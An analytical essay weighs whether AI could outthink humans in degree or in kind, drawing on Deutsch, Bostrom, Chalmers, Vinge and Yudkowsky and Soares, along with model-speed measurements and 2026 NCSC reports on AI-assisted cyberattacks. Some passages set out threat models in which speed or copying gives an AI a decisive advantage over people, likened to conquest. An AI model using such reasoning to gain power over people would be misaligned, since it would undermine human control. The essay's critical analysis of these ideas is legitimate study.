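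The argument about range survives this objection because it requires only that the laws of physics allow brains to be extended, not that anyone will do it soon. *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* objects that radical additions would create a different kind of mind instead of extending a human one. How reassuring the argument is depends on what people are worried about. A parent may be glad to know that, after three centuries of brain engineering, their descendants could understand everything an AI does, but this doesn't help an auditor who is competing with the AI this year.

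### Differences between people

If people differ greatly in what they can learn because their brains differ, hardware would seem to matter more than Deutsch allows. Patel cited a survey in which more than a fifth of American adults were at the lowest level of literacy, unable to do things like total a bank deposit slip. He asked whether these people could have come up with the theory of quantum computing.

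Deutsch said that they could learn it. He accepts that brain damage can put some tasks out of reach, but thinks that a problem affecting so many people must come from their ideas, interests and culture, which he calls software. He gives the example of Brett Hall, a fellow podcaster of Naval's, who would like to speak Mandarin. In Deutsch's view, nothing about Hall's brain prevents him from learning it, but he never will because he will never want it enough. Some of Deutsch's relatives had to emigrate and quickly learned languages they had never expected or wanted to speak.

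Patel then brought up identical twins raised in different families. He said their IQ scores correlate at about 0.8, about as closely as one person's scores on two different days, and that skull size correlates with IQ at about 0.3. Deutsch replied that correlations are everywhere and that the real cause might be something no researcher has measured, such as how well adults treat a child between the ages of three and a half and four and a half. Both families might be responding, without realising it, to the same trait in the twins. Patel found it odd that parents could respond so reliably to a trait that researchers had never identified.

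Patel has the stronger argument in this exchange. Genes could work partly through how other people treat a child, as Pinker also accepts, but Deutsch has no evidence that this accounts for most of the similarity. Pinker told him that genetic differences explain some of the variation in nearly every measurable psychological trait, and that this finding shouldn't be "blown off".

Even so, the twin studies don't refute the claim that everyone has the same range, because they measure how well people do on tests, not what people could understand with unlimited time and help. But they do make the claim less interesting. If a leading physicist and someone who can't total a deposit slip have the same range, then minds with the same range can differ greatly in practice. An AI could be as far ahead of the physicist as the physicist is of the other person, and Deutsch could still say that all three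 have the same range.

### What equal range leaves open

Deutsch's claim is about AGI, and he does not think that better chatbots will lead to it. According to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he would be convinced by a future model that solved quantum gravity and could explain why it had chosen that problem and how it had solved it. He regards anything short of AGI as a tool that lacks creativity. When Patel asked about a program that learned from financial history to make a trillion dollars, Deutsch said that the value would lie in its designer's idea of how to search for trades. Even if that is the right way to assign the credit, the traders on the other side would still have lost their money to someone with a faster machine.

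If the argument is sound, it rules out a difference in kind, at least between people and an AGI, because enough time and technology would close any gap between them. In Deutsch's argument, people use the AI's technology to speed up their own thinking rather than asking the AI for the answer.

Even if all general thinkers share one range, some could still have a decisive advantage over others, because contests such as the bidding for the company have deadlines. By Deutsch's account, all human societies have always had the same range, yet some used better ships and guns to conquer others.

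## The view that speed and memory alone would be decisive

Eliezer Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares also cite conquest as one example in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that groups of people have repeatedly dominated others through fairly small advantages in science, technology and planning. The Spanish conquistadors did so with the same kind of brain as their opponents. In their view, an AI strongly superior to people on only "one or two dimensions" might therefore already have a decisive advantage.

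This view is compatible with Deutsch's, but its supporters have to show that the lead in speed or memory will be large and that such a lead wins contests. The conquistadors' victories are weak evidence for the second point because no one attributes them to faster thinking. The conquistadors had steel weapons, horses and thousands of local allies, and smallpox killed a large share of the people they were fighting.

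### Minds 10,000 times faster

In *Forms of superintelligence*, a chapter of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) imagines a whole brain emulation, which is a computer simulation detailed enough to think as a human brain does. If it ran 10,000 times as fast as a brain, it could read a book in seconds and finish a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. The arithmetic is right, since a four-hour afternoon at the first speed would contain 40,000 hours of thought, or about twenty years of full-time work, and a thousand years of thought at the second would take just under nine hours.

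To such a mind, the outside world would seem almost to stop. Bostrom suggests that a mind running 10,000 times as fast as ours could watch a dropped teacup fall for several hours. A one-metre fall takes about 0.45 seconds, so it would actually seem to last about 75 minutes. Long-distance communication would also seem slow. Light takes about 0.067 seconds to travel halfway round the world, which would feel like more than 18 hours to a mind running a million times as fast as ours. Bostrom therefore expects very fast minds that work together to run in the same building, and to prefer digital work to dealing with slow objects and people.

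This kind of speed helps most with long jobs whose steps must be done in order. The auditor who followed suspicious payments through 200 searches spent ten hours reading and thinking, which would take 3.6 seconds at 10,000 times the speed. Adding people helps much less with such jobs. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for a reading group on Bostrom's book, compares one person running at ten times normal speed with ten ordinary people trying to find a fact on the internet. The fast person would find it ten times sooner than one ordinary person, while the ten people would find it only a bit sooner.

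Bostrom's argument from memory is far less developed than his argument from speed. He thinks digital minds could hold more in working memory than people do, but he warns against comparing human working memory directly with a computer's. He suggests that a larger working memory "might" let a mind grasp at a glance complex relationships that people have to work out by slow calculation. He doesn't estimate how much larger it would be or how much the difference would help.

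His best reason for thinking speed could be enough is that a fast mind could use its time to acquire other advantages. If it lacked better ways of thinking, it could spend a thousand years of its own time working out how to build a mind that had them (a quality superintelligence, in Bostrom's terms). He accepts that people might eventually build one too, but they would take much longer. The argument works only if extra thinking time keeps producing results and the work doesn't consist mostly of waiting for experiments.

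### The speed explosion

One thing a fast mind could work on is its own speed. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, describes how this might lead to a "speed explosion", an idea he traces to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff in 1985 and to an article Yudkowsky wrote in 1996. Suppose that chip designers need two years of work to double the speed of computers. If AIs that think at human speed take over the designing, the first doubling still takes two years. But the AIs then run twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year by the calendar, the third takes six months, and so on:

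2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

In theory, speed becomes infinite after four years. Chalmers points out that the laws of physics rule this out, but he thinks the process might still push speed towards the physical limits, which are probably far above the speed of a brain. Yudkowsky later marked his article obsolete and stopped endorsing its argument from hardware trends.

The sum also counts only design time. If each generation of chips takes another six months to manufacture, ten doublings (about a thousandfold increase) take nine years instead of four, and no later doubling can take less than six months. A thousandfold increase in nine years would still be extraordinary, but rivals would have time to notice it and buy the same chips.

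Chalmers assumes that speed and intelligence are separate, so a mind that only becomes faster does not become more intelligent. By that convention, speed alone could never give an AI an *intelligence* advantage. Bostrom uses the opposite convention and counts a much faster human mind as a superintelligence. They disagree only about how to use the word "intelligence", as in the case of Cara, the trainee who studied quickly but needed as many examples as Ben.

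### Advantages that are neither speed nor memory

Most of these writers expect AI to have other advantages too, and they list them separately. *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) classes serial and parallel processing speed as hardware advantages. It has separate categories for self-improvement, which includes better algorithms and new mental modules, and for cooperation, which includes copying, perfect cooperation and the transfer of skills. Sotala finds that how soon a digital mind could exploit these advantages depends heavily on how hardware grows and how easy minds are to modify.

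Genewein and colleagues list six advantages that grow with computing power in a similar table. Three are about speed and memory: how fast an AI takes in and puts out information, how fast it processes it, and how much it can hold in mind and memorise. The others are the ability to move from one computer to another, to make exact copies that keep their memories, and to share what each copy learns. Copies of the same model can also pool the adjustments that training makes to their weights. Genewein and colleagues add that an AI may not learn to make good decisions just from records of what another AI saw and did.

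These other advantages could be decisive even without speed or memory. If an AI worked at the pace of one experienced auditor and forgot as much, its owner could still make 10,000 copies overnight, while a rival firm would need years to train that many people. The success of a large team of AIs is therefore poor evidence that speed and memory alone are decisive. Yudkowsky and Soares also mention copying and trading experiences, but their remark about one or two dimensions doesn't depend on either.

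More capacity may even be a disadvantage. Genewein and colleagues discuss N. Lawrence's argument that people form deep, compact models of the world because they can take in and pass on so little information. A machine without that limit might never need to form such models. Language models seem to have learned many human abstractions from human text, which weakens the argument, though Genewein and colleagues are unsure whether that is enough.

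### A year of thought in 53 minutes

Yudkowsky and Soares offer a rough calculation of how fast a machine could think. A transistor, the tiny switch that computer chips consist of, can turn on and off at least a billion times a second. They give a hundred times a second as the limit for a neuron's spike, the electrical pulse with which it signals to other neurons. To be cautious, they suppose that a machine would need a thousand switches, one after another, to do the work of one spike:

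1,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000 ÷ 100 = 10,000

The machine would therefore think 10,000 times as fast as a person. A year has about 526,000 minutes, so it would do a year of human thinking in about 53 minutes. Bostrom's figures of 2 billion operations a second for a processor and 200 spikes a second for a neuron give the same result.

Even if the estimate is far off, the machine would still be much faster than a person. If each spike took 10,000 switches in sequence, it would be 1,000 times as fast and would do a year of human thinking in just under nine hours. With a million switches per spike, it would be ten times as fast. Yudkowsky and Soares say that their thousand switches cover only the signal a neuron passes on, and that scientists don't agree on how many transistors it would take to simulate a neuron "choosing" whether to fire. They would be surprised if that took well over a thousand switches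 in a row, because brains do most of their work in parallel.

They present this as an estimate of what is physically possible with existing transistors, and it is a reasonable one. But it assumes someone has built a machine with the right circuits, and it doesn't show how fast any actual AI thinks.

### Clock speed and thinking speed

*Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, a post on LessWrong from the time when GPT-4 was a leading model, shows how much of a chip's speed disappears before a language model has written anything. The chip's clock ticks about a billion times a second, but fetching a number from nearby memory can take anywhere from 30 to 350 ticks. The main work is multiplying huge tables of numbers, and one efficient multiplication takes around 100 microseconds. A typical model has about 100 layers with at least two such multiplications in each, and each has to wait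 for the one before:

200 × 100 microseconds = 20 milliseconds per token

That allows 50 tokens a second. On the chip in the example, each token takes about 28 million ticks of the clock.

The post concludes that there is no meaningful sense in which these models think faster than people, because a brain does roughly as much computing per second as Nvidia's H100, an AI chip of the time, on 20 watts instead of 700. This conclusion goes too far, because the amount of computing a system does per second doesn't determine how quickly it finishes each step. At 50 tokens a second, the model does 10,000 sequential multiplications per second. Bostrom estimates that a brain can't do much more than a hundred sequential operations per second. By that measure the model is about a hundred times as fast, although one multiplication and one round of firing neurons may not accomplish the same amount.

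### How fast current models are

Human and AI output can be compared more directly. People speak at about 150 words a minute and read at about 240. The table compares speech with the output rates of several models measured in 2026, assuming three quarters of a word per token. The first two rates are the earlier Artificial Analysis figures, and the third comes from *DeepSeek V4 Pro gets refreshed*, a news item about a Chinese model released in August. The others are Artificial Analysis measurements listed in MEO Advisors' *Median output throughput (tokens/s)* (2026).

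| Model | Tokens per second | Words per minute | Multiple of human speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 45–49 | 2,000–2,200 | 13–15 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 62 | 2,800 | 19 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78 | 3,500 | 23 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 222 | 10,000 | 67 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 358 | 16,000 | 107 |
| Mercury 2 | 1,075 | 48,000 | 320 |

The most capable models in the table write 13 to 19 times as fast as people talk and 8 to 12 times as fast as people read. That is a large lead, but far less than 10,000 times. GPT-6 Astra writes at almost exactly the rate that the LessWrong post calculated for the much weaker models of its day.

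How long a task takes depends on the number of words used as well as the speed. GPT-6 Astra spent 3 to 19 minutes on each of Artificial Analysis' tasks, enough time to write between 6,000 and 40,000 words, most of which no user would see. A person might solve the same problem with far fewer words in their head. If a model writes 14 times as fast as a person but needs seven times as many words, it finishes in half the time.

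Memory can therefore make an AI faster, as it did for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, by sparing it from working things out again.

On some large jobs the lead is much greater. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI agents ported Bun, a program of about 500,000 lines, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. At ten words a line and 60 words a minute, a typist would need about 35 working weeks just to type that much. But many agents can translate files at the same time, so we can't infer the speed of any one agent from this example.

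A machine can also match people's skill before it becomes faster than they are. A comment under the LessWrong post gives the example of chess programs in 1997, which could play as well as the best people on an ordinary computer, but only with orders of magnitude more time. IBM's Deep Blue needed a supercomputer to play at that level in normal time.

### Why the most capable models are not the fastest

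Making a model larger tends to make it slower. Each token has to pass through every layer in order, so doubling a model from 100 layers to 200 would raise its time per token to 40 milliseconds and cut its speed to 25 tokens a second. Wider layers require larger multiplications. A company can spread these over more chips, but the chips then spend more time exchanging results. Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* has listed Celeris-1 and Mercury 2.5 as the fastest models, while Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5 led on intelligence.

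Developers can avoid part of this trade-off by building models that use only some of their weights at a time. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights but uses only 49 billion, about 3%, for each token. It can therefore store far more knowledge than a model with 49 billion weights, without much more computation per token.

A more drastic solution is to build a chip for one particular model, with a separate circuit for every weight. An engineer who works on AI chips estimated in the comments under the post that this could run a model about a million times as fast as a brain. For a model with 175 billion weights, the chip would need about 310,000 times as much silicon as one H100. Another commenter doubted the estimate because signals would take too long to cross that much silicon, and later layers still could not start until earlier ones finished.

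The engineer didn't expect anyone to build it soon, because slower chips shared by many users earn far more from the same silicon and power. He also thought the physical world would start to limit research at much lower speeds. A mind thousands of times faster than ours may therefore be possible long before it is worth paying for. The most likely buyers would be people in a race that only the first to finish can win.

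### Cyberattack and defence

Computer security has many such contests. Suppose a software company publishes a fix for a security flaw, which also alerts attackers to the flaw. A hospital takes 14 days to install the fix. Attackers who need 20 days to work out how to exploit the flaw are too late, but if an AI cuts this to ten hours, they have almost two weeks to break in. If a second hospital installs the fix in four hours, the attackers fail there with or without the AI. The AI makes them 48 times as fast in both cases, but this is decisive only when it lets them finish before the defender does.

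On 24 November 2026, the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents (*Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, 2026). Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the agents worked faster than human attackers without such tools, searched exhaustively, learned instantly from failure and cost little to run. But the weaknesses they exploited were not new, and the agents had no capability that a typical attacker lacked. The NCSC added that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen.

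Yudkowsky and Soares could fairly cite this as a case in which attackers gained a lot without any new ideas. They were now breaking into organisations that had avoided break-ins for years despite poor security. Chollet, or Narayanan and Kapoor, could reply that the attackers were people with a tool, and that well-prepared organisations mostly kept them out. Both points are right, and together they suggest that greater speed can be decisive against an unprepared opponent but helps little against a prepared one.

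The finding is less clear as evidence about fast thinking. The NCSC warned that an agent can find in minutes a forgotten key (a digital password for software) that might once have gone unnoticed for years. That difference in time doesn't measure how much faster the agent thinks, because for most of those years nobody was looking. Paying someone to check every part of every network would have cost too much. Much of the attackers' gain came from cheap labour that never gets tired, which is closer to the advantage of having many copies.

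Defenders can use AI too. In Martin (2026), *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, says that AI helps people find and fix flaws faster than ever, and that developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. But the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026) warns that defenders can't use AI in the same way as attackers. One likely reason is that an attacker can risk crashing a hospital's computers, while the hospital's staff have to check that a repair won't do so. David Chismon of the NCSC expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defence isn't yet reliable enough. Current attack tools are easy to detect, though later ones may not be.

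The attacks the NCSC described in November relied largely on cheap open models or illegally resold access, so they may understate what the best AI can do. The agency's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), dated 1 December, responded to a test in which two models had solved the hardest hacking exercise built by the UK's AI Security Institute. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), nobody had planted a flaw in the exercise for the models to find. Solving it without a planted flaw suggests greater skill as well as speed.

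The NCSC advised exposing fewer systems to the internet and installing fixes within hours. Taking a system offline protects it from remote attackers of any speed. Installing fixes within hours helps only while attackers need longer than that, and many organisations spend days testing a fix before installing it.

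## The view that a difference in kind needs more than speed

A mind could be fast enough to defeat people without being different in kind from them. In *Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) asked readers to imagine being locked in their homes by masters who think a million times more slowly. He had little doubt that the prisoners would find a way out after some years of planning. Three years for the prisoners would be only a minute and a half for the masters. Vinge called a mind with this kind of advantage weakly superhuman, because it is a human-equivalent mind that runs faster.

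Vinge reserved "strong superhumanity" for something more than speed, and explained the difference with a dog. If someone ran a dog's mind at very high speed, he asked, would a thousand years of "doggy living" add up to any human insight? He evidently thought not. A dog that spent a thousand years with the 2,000 pages of accounts would not learn that the marks on page 212 stand for money.

Vinge's dog example suggests that speed can't make up for an ability a mind lacks altogether, but it doesn't show that people lack any such ability. Deutsch, who denies that general thinkers can differ in kind, could agree with Vinge about the dog and add that people, unlike dogs, can already think about anything. Anyone who expects AI to be strongly superhuman therefore has to say which ability people lack.

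Vinge suggested that strongly superhuman minds would communicate at far higher bandwidths than speech or writing allows, copy and merge parts of themselves, and expand or shrink their self-awareness to suit the problem, though he admitted that it is hard to say precisely what they would be like. His suggestions are mostly about how much minds can share, and it isn't obvious that sharing more would lead to new kinds of thought. For example, one auditor who remembered both page 212 and page 1,640 would connect them as quickly as two auditors who could merge their memories.

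### Quality superintelligence

Bostrom defines a quality superintelligence as a system that is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly better in how it thinks. He concedes that the idea is unclear, since nobody has encountered a mind of higher quality than those of the smartest people. He therefore illustrates it with minds that lack abilities most people have.

Bostrom writes that elephants and whales probably have more raw computing power in their brains than people do, but they have no complex language and can hardly plan far ahead. Chimpanzees and dolphins don't catch up even when people train them intensively, while small, isolated bands of hunter-gatherers have many of the distinctively human abilities. He concludes that these abilities depend largely on particular features of the human brain, not just on its power or on how many people work together. The hunter-gatherers are weaker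 evidence than they look, because even an isolated band has inherited its language and techniques from thousands of earlier generations.

He also mentions people with congenital amusia, who can't recognise a simple tune but are otherwise normal. If recognising tunes needs special circuits in the brain, there may be other useful talents for which no human has the circuits. A person with amusia could use software that identifies tunes by comparing pitches. They could then name a tune correctly without hearing what everyone else hears, but they probably still couldn't write a good song.

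Bostrom argues that a fast mind could build a better one, and he extends this argument to every form of superintelligence. As *Superintelligence 5* explains, he distinguishes the tasks a system can do directly from those it can do indirectly, by first building something better. A very fast mind, a very large and well-organised group of minds and a quality superintelligence could each build the other two in time, so all three can do the same tasks indirectly. People can too if they can eventually build any of the three, but asking a superior mind for the answer doesn't remove a difference in kind between that mind and theirs.

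Bostrom expects a quality superintelligence to have an advantage in direct reach on problems with many interdependent parts and no steps that can be checked separately. He compares them to writing *In Search of Lost Time*, which Proust managed alone and an office building full of hacks probably could not. He admits that we can't clearly see what all these problems are, and thinks a fast enough mind might solve them too. The comparison has a weakness, since Proust had a human brain. It shows that many people can be a poor substitute for one talented person, but that talent doesn't require a different kind of mind.

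### Searching for a better mind

A slow mind has to find a better mind's program before it can simulate that mind. So the difference in quality between them may not be only a difference in speed, even though a person with enough paper can carry out any program by hand.

Suppose that this program is 1,000 bits long, which is absurdly short, and that the only way to find it is to try every sequence of 1,000 zeros and ones. There are 2<sup>1000</sup> of them, or about 10<sup>301</sup>. Extra speed hardly helps with a search like this:

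extra bits searched in the same time = log<sub>2</sub>(speed-up)

A mind that becomes a million times faster can exhaustively search programs only about 20 bits longer than before. If it could previously try every 40-bit program in a year, it can now try every 60-bit program, but it still can't come close to trying every 1,000-bit program. A speedup of 10,000 times adds about 13 bits.

The search is much shorter if the mind can tell when part of the program is right. If it could test each bit separately, it would need at most 1,000 tests, and a million-fold speedup would let it finish a million times sooner. Real searches fall between these extremes. Evolution produced the human brain through a long series of changes, most of which had to be useful or at least harmless at the time, and AI researchers improve their systems by keeping changes that raise performance.

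A fast mind can reach higher quality if it can recognise progress along the way. A dog can't recognise it because it has no idea what to look for, but people evidently can in at least some areas, since they have built machines that play Go better than they do. For the same reason, Bostrom's claim that a speed superintelligence could build a quality superintelligence is plausible. Success isn't guaranteed, though, because some better ways of thinking might look no better than ours until nearly every part is in place.

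Vinge described the human advantage over other animals partly in terms of speed. He wrote that animals often adapt no faster than natural selection allows, while people can try out ideas in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. People gained that speed from a new ability, imagining what would happen if they did something, rather than from quicker nerves. What looks like a difference in speed can therefore come from a difference in how a mind works.

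### When more capacity is enough

In a rival version of this view, the only other thing needed is more capacity. Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024), in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, argue that human minds differ from those of other primates mainly because they can process more information and share it between systems such as memory, attention and learning. They think this increase in quantity led to differences in kind.

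They reject the more popular theories that credit a single special adaptation, such as one for grammar or for understanding other minds. People have to learn languages, mathematics and the use of complex tools, and these skills are so different that an adaptation for one is unlikely to explain the rest. The theories also contradict one another, since the key ability is different in each.

Cantlon and Piantadosi propose that people's larger capacity comes from a greater density of neurons in the cortex, the brain's outer layer. If so, the size of the whole brain is the wrong measure, which could answer Bostrom's point about whales. It could also explain why crows and their relatives, whose brains are small but densely packed with neurons, do about as well as non-human primates on many tests.

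If they are right, other animals should partly succeed at tasks thought to be uniquely human, do measurably worse on basic tests of memory and learning, and sometimes fail completely where a slightly larger capacity would be enough. In one experiment they cite, some chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys learned one or two stages of a puzzle box by watching others. Only the children, aged three and four, learned all three stages. The animals that learned two stages were just one short, but they still couldn't finish the puzzle. The children may also have done better because children are better at learning from others or more inclined to try.

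Language shows more directly why a little extra memory might matter so much. To understand the sentence "The supplier that the firm that the auditor suspected owned sent the bill," a listener has to keep the supplier and the firm in mind while hearing about the auditor, and then return to each in turn. Someone with room for only one unfinished thought would lose track, however fast their mind worked. Most people find even this sentence hard to follow and would rather see it written down.

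Recursion means applying a rule to its own result, as when a speaker puts one clause inside another. The anthropologist Dwight Read argued in 2008 that chimpanzees can hold only about two things in working memory, too few for recursion. He noted that some never learn to crack nuts with stones, which requires handling a nut, a hammer and an anvil together. The psychologist Frederick Coolidge and the archaeologist Thomas Wynn have proposed that human working memory increased late in evolution, after the brain had reached about its present size.

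Human and monkey brains differ in both working memory and organisation, so it is hard to tell how much either change would have achieved alone. *The prefrontal cortex*, a review of research on monkeys and humans, describes a continuum in which working memory is much more highly developed in humans, which fits the idea that greater capacity matters. But it also describes changes in organisation. Working memory takes up most of one large region in rhesus monkeys but only the back of the same region in humans, which leaves room for other functions. Another area, at the very front of the brain, appears to help people connect distant ideas.

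Cantlon and Piantadosi define capacity as the amount of information that a mind can store and move between its parts *per unit of time*. Taken literally, this would make speed a form of capacity. A dog's brain running 1,000 times faster would move 1,000 times as much information per second, but nothing would have changed by the dog's own sense of time. The puzzle box and the nested sentence both depend on how much a mind can hold at once. So if the theory is right, it gives more reason to expect a difference in kind from an AI's larger working memory than from its speed.

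That conclusion extrapolates a long way, from apes to machines. Increasing working memory from two items to four may have made grammar possible, but increasing it from four to 400,000 wouldn't necessarily make something equally new possible. People can also write things down, which apes can't, and a defender of the theory would have to show that notes don't already give people most of the benefit of a larger working memory.

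### Or was it culture?

Other researchers doubt that individual brainpower explains human success at all. Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* (2023) reports the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's view that people are clever because they draw on a shared "cultural brain", which communities build up by passing information from one generation to the next. *What Makes Us Smart?* (2023) likewise attributes achievements such as vaccines and air travel to this sharing of information, not to raw computational capacity.

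The best-known experiment supporting this view, which Esther Herrmann and colleagues published in 2007, compared 105 children aged about two and a half with 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. On problems about the physical world, such as finding hidden rewards and judging quantities, the children and the chimpanzees were each right about 68% of the time, and the orangutans 59%. On social problems, such as copying a solution or using a hint from someone else, the children were right about 74% of the time and the apes about half as often. A larger general capacity should have put the children ahead of the chimpanzees on the physical problems too.

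Cantlon and Piantadosi partly answer this by noting that general abilities such as working memory increase as children get older, so toddlers may not yet have had much more capacity than an adult ape. They also point to human advantages in remembering objects and sequences, in self-control and in the speed of simple learning, none of which an adaptation for social life would obviously explain. But Herrmann's result is still hard for them to explain, because children that young were already far ahead on the social tests.

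Archaeology offers some evidence for both sides. *Humans 40,000 y ago developed a system of conventional signs*, a 2026 study, examined sequences of signs made by some of the first hunter-gatherers in Central Europe. Based on how varied and unpredictable the sequences are, it finds that producing them arguably required about as much information capacity as producing the earliest protocuneiform, the forerunner of writing in Mesopotamia. So people seem to have had a large capacity more than 40,000 years ago. But protocuneiform appeared some 35,000 years later, and within a few centuries writers were using much richer systems. Brains can't have changed much in that time, so culture better explains the later progress.

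The two accounts are partly compatible. A community can build up knowledge only if its members can absorb it, and Cantlon and Piantadosi regard their theory as a complement to versions of the cultural one that include better learning and memory. But the accounts have different implications for AI. If capacity made the difference between apes and people, one machine with a vast working memory might make a similar advance over people, whereas if culture did, more capacity would not be enough, and AI's ability to share what each copy learns might matter more. Laland and Seed (2021), in *Understanding Human Cognitive Uniqueness*, describe what makes human thinking unique as still "poorly understood", which is a good reason not to base a forecast about AI on either account.

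### Regularities too diffuse to explain

In a 2026 post on his blog Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith proposes that nature contains "cloud laws", regularities that technology can exploit but that are too diffuse and complex for any individual to intuit or communicate. An AI could use these laws because its larger working memory can hold huge amounts of data at once, even if it were no cleverer than a person in any other respect.

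For example, suppose that no single sign gives away a fraudulent company, but that its accounts differ from those of honest companies in 400 tiny ways, each of which raises the odds of fraud by 2%. If one company in 1,000 is fraudulent, an auditor who notices four of these signs should still put the chance of fraud at about one in 1,000. If the signs are independent, a system that notices all 400 can multiply the odds by 1.02<sup>400</sup>, or about 2,750, and should put the chance at 73%.

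This would not yet be a difference in kind, since an ordinary statistics program could combine the 400 signs once somebody had listed them. The job is harder if the signs matter only in combination, because 400 signs make 79,800 pairs and about 10.6 million groups of three. Software from 2010 could search many of these combinations too. As the patterns become more complicated, people must leave more of the search to software, and it becomes less clear whether they found the pattern with a tool or an AI found it for them.

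Smith thinks this refutes Chollet's claim that groups of people with conventional software can approach AI's level in science. Someone in the group has to see a pattern before they can tell the others about it, and they can pass on only what fits into an explanation, but a machine can use the whole pattern without simplifying it.

Smith's examples don't support him as well as he thinks. In his main example, language, researchers looked for simple laws of communication for decades without much success, and then language models learned to write like people, although nobody understands quite how. But people already spoke fluently without being able to state the rules. Language is therefore not a cloud law by Smith's own definition, because people can intuit it.

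In the same post, Smith describes the German company Zeiss, which makes mirrors so smooth that if one were as big as Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre tall. Nobody can write down how Zeiss does this, because the knowledge consists of many small tricks spread among its employees, who don't always notice that they are using them. Smith gives this as an example of expertise that AI could spread faster. It is also an example of an organisation successfully using knowledge that no member could intuit or communicate as a whole.

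Plasmas, turbulent air and economies are better candidates, since neither individuals nor organisations have mastered them. But Smith says only that they *might* follow cloud laws. They could instead be chaotic, in which case a larger memory would help much less. His argument would be far stronger if an AI learned to control one of them and the best scientists could neither reproduce nor understand its method, even with years of study and all the ordinary software they wanted. The AI results that Smith mentions from mathematics don't meet this standard. After an AI disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old problem, the mathematician Terence Tao used AI to help him understand the solution. This suggests that humans lagged behind AI in finding the answer, but not necessarily in understanding it.

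### More than one scale

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that minds can't all be placed on a single scale, with dogs below people and a superintelligence above them. Talk of a gap between minds suggests such a scale. Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in different environments. There are a great many possible goals and environments, and no natural way to decide how much each should count.

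Suppose an auditor scores 30 out of 100 at finding inconsistencies in documents and 80 at judging whether a supplier on the phone is lying, while an AI scores 95 and 40. If both tasks count equally, the AI wins by 67.5 to 55. If judging the supplier counts for three quarters of the total, the auditor wins by 67.5 to 53.75. Either weighting might make sense for a particular job, but we can't tell from the totals which of the two is more intelligent in general.

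Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI a "strange intelligence" because its mixture of strengths and weaknesses is unlike a typical person's. Some image-recognition programs, for instance, reliably identify objects but make absurd mistakes when someone alters a picture in ways that people can't see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel prefer Andrew Ilyas and colleagues' explanation of these mistakes to the view of critics who took them as proof that the programs understood nothing. Ilyas and colleagues found in 2019 that such programs respond consistently to real image features that people can't see. These features are perhaps the nearest thing so far to Smith's diffuse regularities, although people could still discover them by experiment.

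They conclude that one ridiculous error doesn't show that an AI lacks general intelligence, and that an excellent IQ score doesn't show that it has broad abilities. The same caution applies to differences in kind, because an AI might be permanently beyond people in one area, such as detecting faint patterns in millions of records, and only faster than them in another.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel also predict that people will probably keep some advantages as long as human minds and AI systems are built differently, and that a superintelligence better at virtually everything is therefore unlikely. This doesn't follow from their argument about scales. A system that is better at every task comes out ahead however the tasks are weighted, and a difference in design doesn't prevent a system from being better at every task. A pocket calculator works nothing like an abacus and is still better at nearly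 every sum. Smith observes that the remaining human advantages tend to disappear almost as quickly as people identify them.

Even if people keep some advantages over AI, those advantages may not matter in a contest. Some chimpanzees are very good at remembering numerals that flash briefly on a screen, but this doesn't help them against people who want to cut down their forest.

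## What extra thinking time buys

A thinker who can make some progress on a problem will usually make more with extra time, though Vinge's dog would gain nothing from a thousand extra years. The benefit varies greatly with the task. People add up a column of figures no better in an hour than in ten minutes, but a chess player can study one position for a week and still find something new on the last day.

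### How quickly the work grows

A company that compares every payment with every other does four times as much work when the number of payments doubles. If its computer becomes a million times faster, it can compare a thousand times as many payments in the same time.

For other problems, the work grows much faster. In the search for a better mind's program, each extra bit doubled the work, so a million-fold speedup added only about 20 bits. Dividing property can be just as hard. Suppose two partners are closing their firm and want to divide its assets, worth $960,000, so that each gets exactly $480,000. Any asset can go to either partner, so each additional asset doubles the number of possible divisions. With 60 assets, a computer that checks a billion divisions a second needs 37 years to check them all.

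The table shows how much larger a problem a faster thinker can finish in the same time. GPT-6 Astra writes about 14 times as fast as people speak, and Yudkowsky and Soares estimate that existing transistors would allow a 10,000-fold speedup.

| How the work grows | 14 times faster | 10,000 times faster | A million times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to size | 14 times as large | 10,000 times as large | A million times as large |
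| With the square of size | 3.7 times as large | 100 times as large | 1,000 times as large |
| Doubles with each item | 4 more items | 13 more items | 20 more items |

A good idea can be worth more than any of these speedups. Instead of trying whole divisions, the partners could list every total that one of them might receive. They would take the assets one at a time and add each asset's value to all the totals already on the list. If the values are in whole dollars, the list never needs more than about 480,000 entries, so 60 assets take at most 29 million additions. The original, slow computer finishes in a fraction of a second. For this problem, the idea is worth a speedup of about 40 billion. (A fast mind would, of course, also have more time to come up with the idea.)

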